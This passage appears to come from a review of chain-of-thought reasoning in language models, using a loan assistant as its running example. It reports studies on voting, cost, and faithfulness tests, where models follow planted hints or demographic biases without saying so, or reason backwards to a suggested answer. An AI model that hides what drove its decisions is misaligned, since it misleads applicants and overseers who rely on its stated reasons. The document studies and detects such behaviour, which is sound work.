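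Reasoning often does not improve accuracy on simple tasks. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that it helped models label fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but lowered scores on simpler sentiment tasks in 36% to 57% of cases. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which had models predict individual people's survey answers, reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on single characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on single-character tasks.

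The broadest comparison in medicine is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. Weaker models lost a good deal of accuracy when using a chain of thought, while stronger ones held up fairly well. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to keep records private therefore has particular reason to test it both with and without a chain of thought.

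Reasoning will probably help the lender's assistant calculate a debt ratio or apply a rule with three conditions. It may not help with sorting applicants' notes by topic, and the lender can turn reasoning off for that task if its own tests show no loss of accuracy.

### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

Because the software draws tokens at random, a model can reason well on one run and make a mistake on the next. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling many chains for the same question and keeping the most common final answer. With 40 chains, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method, called self-consistency, needs answers that software can count, such as "approve" and "decline", so it can't choose between drafts of a letter.

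Suppose the lender samples five recommendations, each right 70% of the time and independent of the others. The majority is right if at least three are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84%. If the samples share all their errors, for example because the same misleading line in a bank statement misleads every one of them, they are right or wrong together and the majority stays at 70%.

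Even without a shared mistake of that kind, voting helps less when some applications are harder than others. If each sample is right 90% of the time on half the applications and 50% of the time on the rest, the average is still 70%, but a majority vote of five samples raises it only to about 75%. On an application where each sample is right 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 16%.

Voting can work on a maths problem even when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a correct answer with a 30% chance of being chosen can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over many values. A choice between approving and declining has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. The large gains on maths tests are therefore a poor guide to how much voting would help the lender.

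Voting can fail on harder tests too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered two small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives the shares as 56.6% and 65.7%.

Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes errors more alike by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one maths test, they matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. But reasoning also cut, from 37% to 14%, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Voting still helped, but five matching answers from a reasoning model can all contain the same mistake.

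### The cost in time and tokens

A longer chain delays the answer. In *Synthetic Personalities*, reasoning made predictions 3 to 21 times slower, depending on the model, and changed accuracy by no more than two points.

Deployers usually pay by the token as well. If the assistant writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token letter, the lender pays for 11 times as much output as it would for the letter alone. Voting over five samples raises that to 55 times. The samples can run in parallel, so voting adds little delay.

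Sampling several chains and voting on the answer improves accuracy less when the model is already good. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, combined up to 20 chains from Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The smaller model gained 0.4 points on questions that draw on several documents, using about 20 times the tokens. The larger one went from 98% to 99.6% on a maths test, using about 15 times the tokens. The study was small, and its tests may be too easy for these models, so voting may still be worthwhile on harder work. Loo also describes earlier methods that stop sampling once the answers agree, one of which used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with almost no loss of accuracy.

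Even a small reduction in errors may justify a few extra minutes and several thousand tokens for a decision on a £15,000 loan, but the extra time and tokens do little for a customer asking for a branch's opening hours.

### Templates that prescribe the steps

A deployer can also use the chain of thought as a control by prescribing the steps the model must write. The lender's template might require the assistant to quote the applicable policy clause, compare the relevant figure from the file with each eligibility rule, check its draft conclusion against those rules, and only then give a recommendation.

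When Wei and colleagues had models give the answer before the reasoning, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting disappeared, because text written after an answer can't influence it. A form that asks for a "recommendation" and then a "reason" has the same problem if the model has no built-in reasoning. The order matters less for a reasoning model, which writes its chain of thought before it reaches the first field, but the model may have settled on a recommendation before it starts on the template.

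Each part of the template gives the lender something different to check. When the assistant quotes a clause, ordinary code can confirm that the words appear in the policy manual, but it can't confirm that the clause applies to the applicant. When the assistant lists the figures for each rule, a loan officer can compare them with the bank statements.

Code should do the arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution, such as turning a question into equations, from carrying it out. They found that chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and that models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to solver software. The lender's assistant could extract £650, £300 and £2,500 from the file, and a few lines of code could then calculate the 38% and compare it with the cap.

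Asking the model to verify its conclusion may catch a skipped rule or a wrong sum. It is less likely to catch a misreading of the file, since a model that misread a payment once may well misread it again. The model may also skip some of the template's instructions, and the template may change how often the assistant approves a loan, much as a request for reasons changed hiring rates in Gerszberg and colleagues' test.

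A rise in accuracy doesn't show that a completed template explains the decision, even if it looks like an explanation. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can also raise accuracy without explaining anything. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but left open what computation actually produced it. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate and to monitor models, but not rely on them as explanations without further tests. If turning on reasoning makes the lender's recommendations five points more accurate, the lender learns that reasoning helps on average, but not whether the missed card payment in one applicant's chain of thought contributed to her refusal.

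## Testing whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

Suppose the lender wants to know whether the missed card payment in the assistant's chain of thought influenced the refusal. The lender has to change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the text more carefully won't settle the question. Researchers mainly do this by planting a hint in the question, damaging the chain of thought, or altering a fact in the input. None of these tests requires access to the model's activations, so a deployer that rents its model can run most of them.

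### What a faithful explanation has to do

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance means that each written step makes a difference to the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant. The lender could change "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" in the chain and have the model continue from there. If the model still declines, the missed payment probably did not affect the decision.

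Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the written reasoning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, but someone has added a false line to the prompt giving the total as 32 cm. The model may derive the third side correctly, then copy 32 from the false line without mentioning it.

An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that was critical to the answer. The refusal letter is incomplete if the postcode also counted.

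Soundness means that the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. It makes more sense to treat soundness as optional. If the assistant misread 38% as 83%, wrote the wrong figure in its chain of thought and declined the loan because of it, the chain would accurately explain a bad decision and would be useful to the lender.

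Barez and colleagues defend holding models to this standard, even though people also give reasons that are not their real ones. They argue that others can check a person's account against documents, while users often take a chain of thought on trust. They add that training can push a model to hide what drives its answers, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways that nobody may inspect a human mind.

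Many researchers trust the chain of thought without testing it. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to rate how heavily each paper relied on the chain as interpretation. According to these ratings, 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that would fail if the chain did not reflect the model's computation. The share was 40% in medicine and 38% in autonomous robotics, and the overall share did not decline over the period.

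The overall figure is probably too high. A human reader classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's ratings, and disagreed with it on 10 papers that it had placed in the top two levels. A random sample of 100 should contain about 22 such papers, so nearly half of these ratings may be wrong. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought as a component, for example to compute a training reward, without claiming that the chains of thought explained the model. Barez and colleagues ran additional manual checks on the medical, legal and robotics papers, so the shares for those fields should be more reliable.

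### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a suggestion that a particular wrong option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, that suggests the explanation is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they ordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had chosen. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed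 the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

More recent results are mostly higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions, 300 from the broad MMLU exam and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. Five of the six hints were sentences or tags in the prompt that attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, the question's metadata, the automatic grader's key, or a database that someone had entered without authorisation. The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A.

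Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer was the suggested one. The five text hints did this 10,276 times. He then calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

With Claude Sonnet 4 judging the chains, the overall rate was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

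DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Disclosure also varied widely with the type of hint. Models were least likely to disclose that they had followed their own supposed earlier answer, and most likely to disclose that they had used a leaked answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A lender therefore can't assume that a model that discloses one kind of influence will disclose another.

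### The choice of judge

Young scored the same 10,276 cases a second way. A program first searched each chain for telltale words such as "professor" or "answer key" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models then voted on the chains without a match. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

| Source of the suggested answer | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and vote |
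|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer database | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most about the professor hint because the word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C, works through the problem and also arrives at C. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge could reasonably decide either way.

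The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by word search and vote (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's judgement (68.3%). A hospital choosing between two models on their published faithfulness rates should first check that the same judge scored both with the same instructions.

Chance may also have lowered the rates. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the changes in answers may have been unrelated to the hint. If such an answer happened to match the suggested option and the model didn't mention the hint, Young counted that as a failure. This would matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, where only 650 of nearly 6,000 responses changed.

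### Acknowledgements that the user never sees

A model can mention a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer separately for hint-related words in 10,506 responses from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, in both parts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never used any of the words in its answer, though 93% of its chains contained them.

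The search probably exaggerates the gap. Its word list included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and a chain of thousands of tokens is more likely to contain one by accident than a short answer is. The result is still a problem for the lender, because its letters come from the answer. If its provider hides the raw reasoning, the lender may never see the acknowledgement.

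Two medical studies tested hints on a smaller scale. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added a line naming the supposedly correct option to 100 medical exam questions. When the line was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the named option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The paper also describes MedOmni-45°, a test of medical reasoning under seven hint conditions, in which no model combined good performance with both openness about hints and resistance to misleading ones.

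Afolabi and colleagues also repeated a version of Turpin's letter-position test, but the cue had almost no effect. When the favoured letter was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. A cue that swayed models in 2023 may not sway later ones, and a hint test can't measure disclosure if the model ignores the hint.

### When silence about a hint is harmless

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. If that argument produces the answer, the written steps are relevant and the answer depends on them, although the chain omits what prompted the model to reconsider.

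How much this omission matters depends on the use. Someone checking a mathematical proof can judge the argument on its merits. But if an applicant's postcode led the assistant to search her file harder for faults, the refusal letter could cite real faults that led to the decision and still omit the fact she most needs to challenge it. Barez and colleagues regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous, even if hint tests overstate it.

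They also point out that a model may always acknowledge hints and still write steps that don't affect its answer, or leave out influences that nobody planted. A high score on a hint test is therefore weak evidence that a whole explanation is faithful.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

In a perturbation test, a researcher deletes or alters part of a chain of thought the model has written, then has the model continue to a new answer. If the answer rarely changes, the steps probably did little to produce it. Lanham and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing. They found that the chain's influence on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

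*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on medical exam questions. It covered 14 models: nine open models with 7 to 14 billion weights (four of them specialised in medicine), two open reasoning models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study generated about 364,000 responses using 30 edits, 17 of which altered the chain of thought. Some of these kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the steps. Others deleted a step, changed a number, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted an irrelevant remark.

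The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. The nine open models without reasoning training also did about as well without a chain of thought, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

Xu and colleagues call such chains decorative, meaning that they do not cause the choice of answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which would also require the chain to misdescribe what did cause the choice. A decorative chain might still help a doctor check the answer, though the study did not test this.

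The edits were fairly mild, however, because the model could still see the question and solve it again from scratch. A model given only the first quarter of its chain could also regenerate the missing steps before answering, and so reach the same answer even if it needed all of them. Accuracy can also miss changes in the answers, since an edit that makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong ones correct leaves it unchanged.

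The choice of questions also matters. Medical exams mostly test recall, and chain of thought adds little accuracy on such tests. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that models rely more on the chain in harder tasks, where they need their intermediate results, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. When the assistant adds £650 and £300 and divides the total by the applicant's income, the written 950 may well affect the answer. Xu and colleagues' result is better evidence about a model picking a drug from four options than about a model doing this calculation.

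Afolabi and colleagues obtained a similar result with current commercial models. They redacted one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again, and only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer. Redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but this comparison is weak evidence because each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

### Unnatural edits and spare routes

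An edited chain of thought may be text that the model would never have written. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may then behave unpredictably, so its answer could change because the text is strange rather than because the missing step was important. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to separate the two explanations.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because models can often reach the same answer in more than one way. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model still gave 12. It may have memorised the fact, or another part of its computation may have taken over. Barez and colleagues conclude that the deleted step was not causally relevant. But the model may have used the step originally and still been able to reach 12 without it, so the test shows only that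 the step was not necessary.

Some evidence avoids both problems because it comes from chains that nobody edited. In earlier work, Arcuschin and others found models that made a mistake in their reasoning and later used the right value without comment. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle problem in which the model calculates a side as 16 but then adds 13. The written steps give a different total, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text. A reader can spot such a gap without special access. The lender could use a program to recalculate each figure in a chain and flag any result that the next step doesn't use.

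### Editing the patient's details

The other 13 edits in Xu and colleagues' study altered the question and had the model answer from scratch. Their main result comes from the edits that changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding (for example, from "reports" to "does not report"), or reversed a word for severity. In one case, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness. A Llama model still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

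The table covers 10,615 such edits across the 11 open models. Xu and colleagues did not store the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain contained the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not contain it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In 72.9% of cases, the edit showed up in neither the chain nor the answer. Xu and colleagues used a word search to decide whether the chain contained the new detail, which would have missed a chain that expressed "chronic" as a longer course of illness. When they had a language model judge the chains by meaning instead, the share rose slightly, to 74.3%. For most models it was between 68% and 96%. The main exceptions were an open reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 50.9%, and Meditron-7B, at 25.6%, whose answers were often unstable.

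Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them both considered the original answer still defensible or the case ambiguous. A careful doctor could therefore also have kept the same answer in most cases, which considerably weakens the evidence that the models ignored what they read.

If the answer should not change, the models did nothing wrong by keeping it. Leaving the new detail out of the explanation is not clearly a fault either, because completeness covers only factors that were critical to the answer, and a detail that left the answer unchanged may not have been one. A doctor who learns that a patient is 75 rather than 45 might prescribe the same drug and have no reason to mention age. The 72.9% is therefore not a rate of unfaithful explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could take in a detail and rightly disregard it without comment, and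 they rely on the edited chains and the direct answers to support their conclusion. Together, the three results make a reasonable case that these models' chains have little effect on their answers to exam questions.

The answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and in about 85% of those the chain never mentioned the new detail. These omissions are more worrying than those where the answer stayed the same, because the edit probably affected the answer. Meditron-7B, which answered only 24% of the original questions correctly, contributed many of these cases, but the proportion that omitted the detail is the same without it.

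The clinicians also assessed 75 questions on which a model's answer had changed, and both judged the change harmful in 10 of them (13.3%). In one of these, a model switched to a non-urgent answer for a patient with signs of sepsis after the patient's demographic details were edited.

Xu and colleagues also tried to solve the problem with instructions. They told GPT-4o-mini and one open model to make the final answer follow from the written steps, and to revise the reasoning if it did not. This changed scores by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, on their measure of whether answers responded to the right edits.

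### Changing one fact about a person

A counterfactual test, like the earlier one with the applicant's postcode, changes a detail in the input and leaves the chain of thought unedited. Researchers compare the model's decisions on the two versions and check whether its explanations mention the changed detail. Atanasova and colleagues tested written explanations this way in 2023, using automatic edits to the inputs. Counterfactual testing is the most useful of the three approaches for the lender because it tests influences that occur in real applications.

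Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used it to look for what they call unverbalised biases, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but do not appear among its stated reasons. They use "bias" only descriptively and leave the user to judge whether a given influence is unfair.

Their definition has two parts. Take each application and write one version with a feature and one without it. Let D⁺ be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the feature, and D⁻ the number that it accepts only without it. The feature is an unverbalised bias if

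1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain, and
2. the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision flipped.

The first part uses McNemar's test, which ignores every application that received the same decision twice. If the feature has no effect, random flips should go in both directions about equally often. In its simplest form, the test calculates

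(D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻)

With 30 flips each way, the result is zero. With 40 one way and 20 the other, it is about 6.7, and a result at least that large would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. The researchers can therefore separate a real effect from the randomness in a model's output, even though they run each version only once.

In the second part, a feature counts as cited only if the model treats it as relevant to the decision or explicitly dismisses it. Most features were cited either very often or very rarely, so a somewhat different threshold would have given similar results.

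### Religion in loan applications

In one example close to the lender's case, Claude Sonnet 4 decided 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9 × 10⁻⁷). When the two versions received different decisions, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion.

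In one pair of applications, the model called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in the one it rejected, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the one it approved. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a loan officer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part.

From the p-value, we can also estimate that roughly 350 of the 2,500 applications received different decisions in their two versions, with about 220 changes favouring the minority religion and 130 going against it. So most of the changes were probably random, and the bias appears in the larger number favouring the minority religion.

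### Searching for biases nobody has thought of

In earlier studies of this kind, researchers decided what to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step. A language model read 30 sample applications, without the decisions, and proposed features that might affect the decision, along with instructions for adding and removing each one. Another model then discarded edits that changed more than the intended feature, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

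Testing many features creates false alarms. If a researcher tests 50 features that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, two or three will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% threshold by the number of features. They also tested in stages and stopped early when the evidence for a feature was strong or unlikely to become so, which cut the cost by about a third.

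They applied the method to seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, the 2,500 loan applications, and 1,500 university applications. In the loan task, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points without this appearing in their stated reasoning. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants whose English seemed proficient by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4. Across all three tasks, every unverbalised gender bias favoured women, and every unverbalised bias involving race or ethnicity favoured minority groups. Gerszberg and colleagues also found a gender bias in favour of women in hiring.

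Few lenders would think to test whether formal writing affects a model's decisions, and such an effect could disadvantage applicants with less education or a different first language. But some undisclosed influences may be legitimate. A university that reads personal statements, for example, presumably wants good writing to count.

Grok 4.1 Fast had far fewer unverbalised biases than most of the other models, partly because it mentioned demographics so often. In one hiring case, it inferred from a first name that the candidate probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the finances. The definition counts this as citing the feature, so a model can pass this part of the test by calling the background irrelevant even when it affected the decision.

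In the one direct comparison, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the same number of unverbalised biases in the loan task as a related model without reasoning training. In hint tests, however, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not have the same reasoning training. Reasoning models may be better at reporting an explicit suggestion in the prompt than at reporting the influence of a name.

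### How far to trust a counterfactual test

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately biased Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. They told the model not to mention the bias in its reasoning in 40 tests, and to state it openly in another 40. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the openly stated ones as hidden. This is encouraging, though an instructed bias may be easier to detect than one that comes from training.

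The method also depends on a language model to decide what counts as citing a reason. That model agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples. It mostly erred by finding a citation where the readers saw none, so the method probably misses some biases. The method can also report too many biases, because it checks for the feature itself and can overlook a cited stand-in, such as an activity associated with one group.

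The edits are a weaker part of the test because the language model that wrote them produced some odd combinations, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. If the oddity changes the tested model's answer, the test counts that change as an effect of religion. For about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size includes zero, so the smaller effects need confirmation.

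The method can find only biases that the first language model proposes. Different runs on the same model and task also found somewhat different biases. With Gemma 3 12B, for example, all five runs found a gender bias, and four found one related to English proficiency. A lender should add its own candidates, such as postcodes, and take an empty result to mean only that the method found nothing among the features it tried.

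The lender would also need around 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point effect in a single test, assuming its assistant's decisions flipped about as often as in the religion example. It would need more if it tested many features at once. The result would describe the assistant's average behaviour but would not settle why one applicant was refused, since some 130 of the 350 flips in the religion example went against the overall trend. For her file, the lender would still need the repeated runs described earlier.

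## What measurements inside the model show, and whether they can correct it

In behavioural tests, researchers infer a model's reasons from changes in the text it produces. Those who have the model's weights can also record its activations, look for particular information in them, and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

### Probes, attribution graphs and activation edits

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many labelled inputs, record its activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

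p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the researchers fit to the labelled examples, and p is the estimated probability of the label. The language model itself does not change.

A probe establishes only a correlation. An applicant's postcode is on the application form, so a probe will probably be able to read it from the activations of the lender's assistant whether or not the model uses it in the decision.

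An attribution graph maps how a model arrived at one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and tried it on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. The method breaks activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number near 60". The graph then links features in the prompt to features in later layers and to the output. Because researchers build the graph from a simplified stand-in for the model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. They test it by activating, suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph, as the blogger ht0324 explains in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of this work.

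An activation edit changes the numbers while the model is running. The most common form, called steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αu

Here u might be the average difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, and α sets the strength of the edit. If answers change when researchers push the activations along u, but not when they push equally hard in random directions, that is evidence that u influences the answer. Without the random comparison, researchers can't rule out that the edit just disrupted the model.

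### Computation that differs from the explanation

Barez and colleagues describe two cases that Lindsey and colleagues examined with attribution graphs in 2025. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, used several methods at once to add 36 and 59. Some features acted like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives the rough size of the sum. Others computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

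That explanation shows that a model's account of its own method can describe how people usually do a task rather than what the model computed. It is not evidence about a chain of thought, because the model gave it after the answer, in reply to a separate question.

In the other case, the reasoning came before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Someone reading only the text would see a calculation that happened to confirm the hint.

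A hint test could have shown that the hint changed the answer, but the graph also shows where the hint entered the working. Jia and Mu (2026) note in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that such tracing is labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. These two cases therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Answers settled before the chain ends

Probes take little enough compute to run on hundreds of chains. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used them to find out how early a model's final answer is present in its activations. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three ways of predicting the answer from an unfinished chain. The first used a probe to read the activations up to that point. The second cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately.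 The third had another language model read the text and name the answer it had reached, if any.

An ordinary linear probe on a single token did little better than guessing, so Boppana and colleagues used a probe that learns which positions in the chain to weight most heavily.

On the broad MMLU exam, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the chain, well before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the chain. A score near zero means they improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two exams was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

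In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and stayed that way to the end. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. In a response to a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that fits Python 2, then switched at about the point where the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

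Boppana and colleagues call chains of the first kind "performative", which goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a model that favours an answer and then checks it would produce the same measurements whenever the check confirmed the answer. But the text can still mislead readers about how open the question was. A loan officer who reads two pages of arguments for and against an applicant may think the decision was close when the answer was already predictable at the first line.

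Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation were about half as frequent in responses where the probe was confident throughout. However, the researchers found that these steps did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" does not show that the model was changing its answer at that moment.

A deployer with access to the activations could use such a probe to save money. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy.

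### Why the text and the computation diverge

Barez and colleagues propose two main causes. One is that a model carries out many operations in parallel but writes its chain of thought as a single sequence of steps. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division at the same time, but its written explanation will usually give only one of these methods.

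The other cause is redundancy, the spare internal routes that can take over when researchers delete a written step.

Most of the evidence for both causes comes from small models. For example, the study by Dutta and colleagues that found parallel pathways used Llama-2 7B. Barez and colleagues expect the same in larger models because the basic architecture is the same. The addition example supports this for one commercial model, but only on a very simple task. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer tended to be readable earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the mismatch does not seem to disappear with size.

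Parallel computation makes an explanation unfaithful only when the route that decided the answer is the one left out.

Boppana and colleagues also point to training, in which developers mainly reward reasoning models for correct final answers. This encourages relevant and mostly accurate text, but doesn't reward the model for being brief or for stating early that it has settled on an answer. Rewarding faithfulness directly is hard. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistent explanations in training with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect what caused their answers.

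### When the written steps do real work

Jia and Mu tested how a task's difficulty affects the influence of a written chain of thought on a model's answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning puzzles, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

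| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu ran further comparisons on Gemma because the edits differed between the tests. False statements on GSM8K misled the model only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task misled it 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered much more than the kind of edit. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's model, probably because its training for reasoning made it better at recovering from errors.

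The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. Human readers checked a random sample of Gemma's responses and found that the model followed the error in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order as under automatic scoring, but the differences between them are smaller.

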